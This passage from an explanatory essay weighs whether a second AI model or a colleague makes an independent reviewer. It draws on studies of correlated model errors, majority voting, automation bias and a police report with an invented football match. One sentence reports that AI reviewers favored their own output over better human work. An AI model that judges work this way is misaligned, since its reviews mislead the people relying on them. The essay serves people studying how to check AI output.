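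Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations by having pairs of language models judge the same claims, using 15 open-weight models and five sets of claims. With one method of reading a model's judgment from its internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for the same family. With another method it was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. A company choosing an AI reviewer should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

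### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap in a larger group. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

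For nine models, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

Kohli puts the comparable figure for human annotators at 5.8 effective votes, which suggests that people's mistakes overlap less. But the comparison favors people, because the answer counted as correct was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On ambiguous sentences, the models may have shared a reasonable reading that most annotators didn't choose.

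Results are similar on questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. When models had to write their own answers to a set of science questions, as in a market report, instead of picking from a list, 12.7% of the questions were missed by every model.

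Better models may not make AI review more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. An AI reviewer can also be biased, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A second AI can still be worth using to flag claims for a person to check. A majority vote fails when most of the models share an error, but one dissenting model is enough to flag a claim. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. However, investigating every disagreement among 15 models would be a lot of work for a manager.

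Anthropic recommends having a fresh AI agent review the work, because one that took no part in writing it is more likely to catch mistakes. A fresh agent isn't influenced by the earlier conversation, but if it uses the same model, it has the same gaps in its knowledge. Giving the reviewer different evidence may help more. If two assistants read the same ministry page about a subsidy and the page doesn't mention when the subsidy ends, both will probably miss the problem, even if different companies built them. An assistant that starts from the text of the law is more likely to catch it.

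### Colleagues as second readers

A colleague brings different experience, but may make the same mistake for other reasons. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared people using an automated aid alone in a flight simulator with two-person crews sharing one. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions.

The same could happen with the cargo-bike report if the manager hands it to a colleague with a note that the figures look fine. The colleague then has the manager's opinion as well as the assistant's, and the manager and colleague may each assume the other has checked the subsidy. The colleague's review is more independent if they read the report before discussing it, and more useful if they know something the manager doesn't.

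### What tools leave to the user

People who favor teaching competencies can reply that someone still has to judge every flag. Suppose a second AI flags eight of the report's 40 claims, including three of the four errors. This makes errors easier to find, since three in eight flagged claims are wrong, compared with one in ten across the whole report. But a manager who can't tell which three are wrong must either accept all eight or throw out five correct claims with the errors. Automation bias toward the checking tool may also lead the manager to stop reading the 32 unflagged claims, one of which is wrong.

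The trial with colored lights can't show how much of this skill a tool can replace, because every physician in it had been trained. Researchers would need to test the lights with untrained physicians too. If the lights helped them just as much, training would matter less than its defenders think.

Users can also create friction for themselves. Human Resources Director's *Want AI to make your workforce smarter?* (2026) describes a study led by Monideepa Tarafdar of 45 knowledge workers at an American public university. Those who deliberately used AI to challenge their own ideas tended to perform better. For example, someone designing a course might ask for five reasons it could fail. The cargo-bike manager could do the same with any assistant, without waiting for its developer to add a feature. Users need some judgment to assess the answers, because an assistant asked for five objections will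 usually supply five, even if the plan has fewer faults.

The second part of the reply is that people use many tools whose design their employer doesn't control. Staff at West Midlands Police used Copilot without authorization, so forced pauses in an approved assistant would not have kept the invented football match out of the force's report. This is a strong argument against relying on the design of one tool, but a weaker one against changing the workflow, because an employer can decide what a document must contain before it goes out, whichever tool produced it. If the force had required a source for every past match in its report, and a second person to open each source, somebody would have had to look for a record of Maccabi Tel Aviv playing West Ham.
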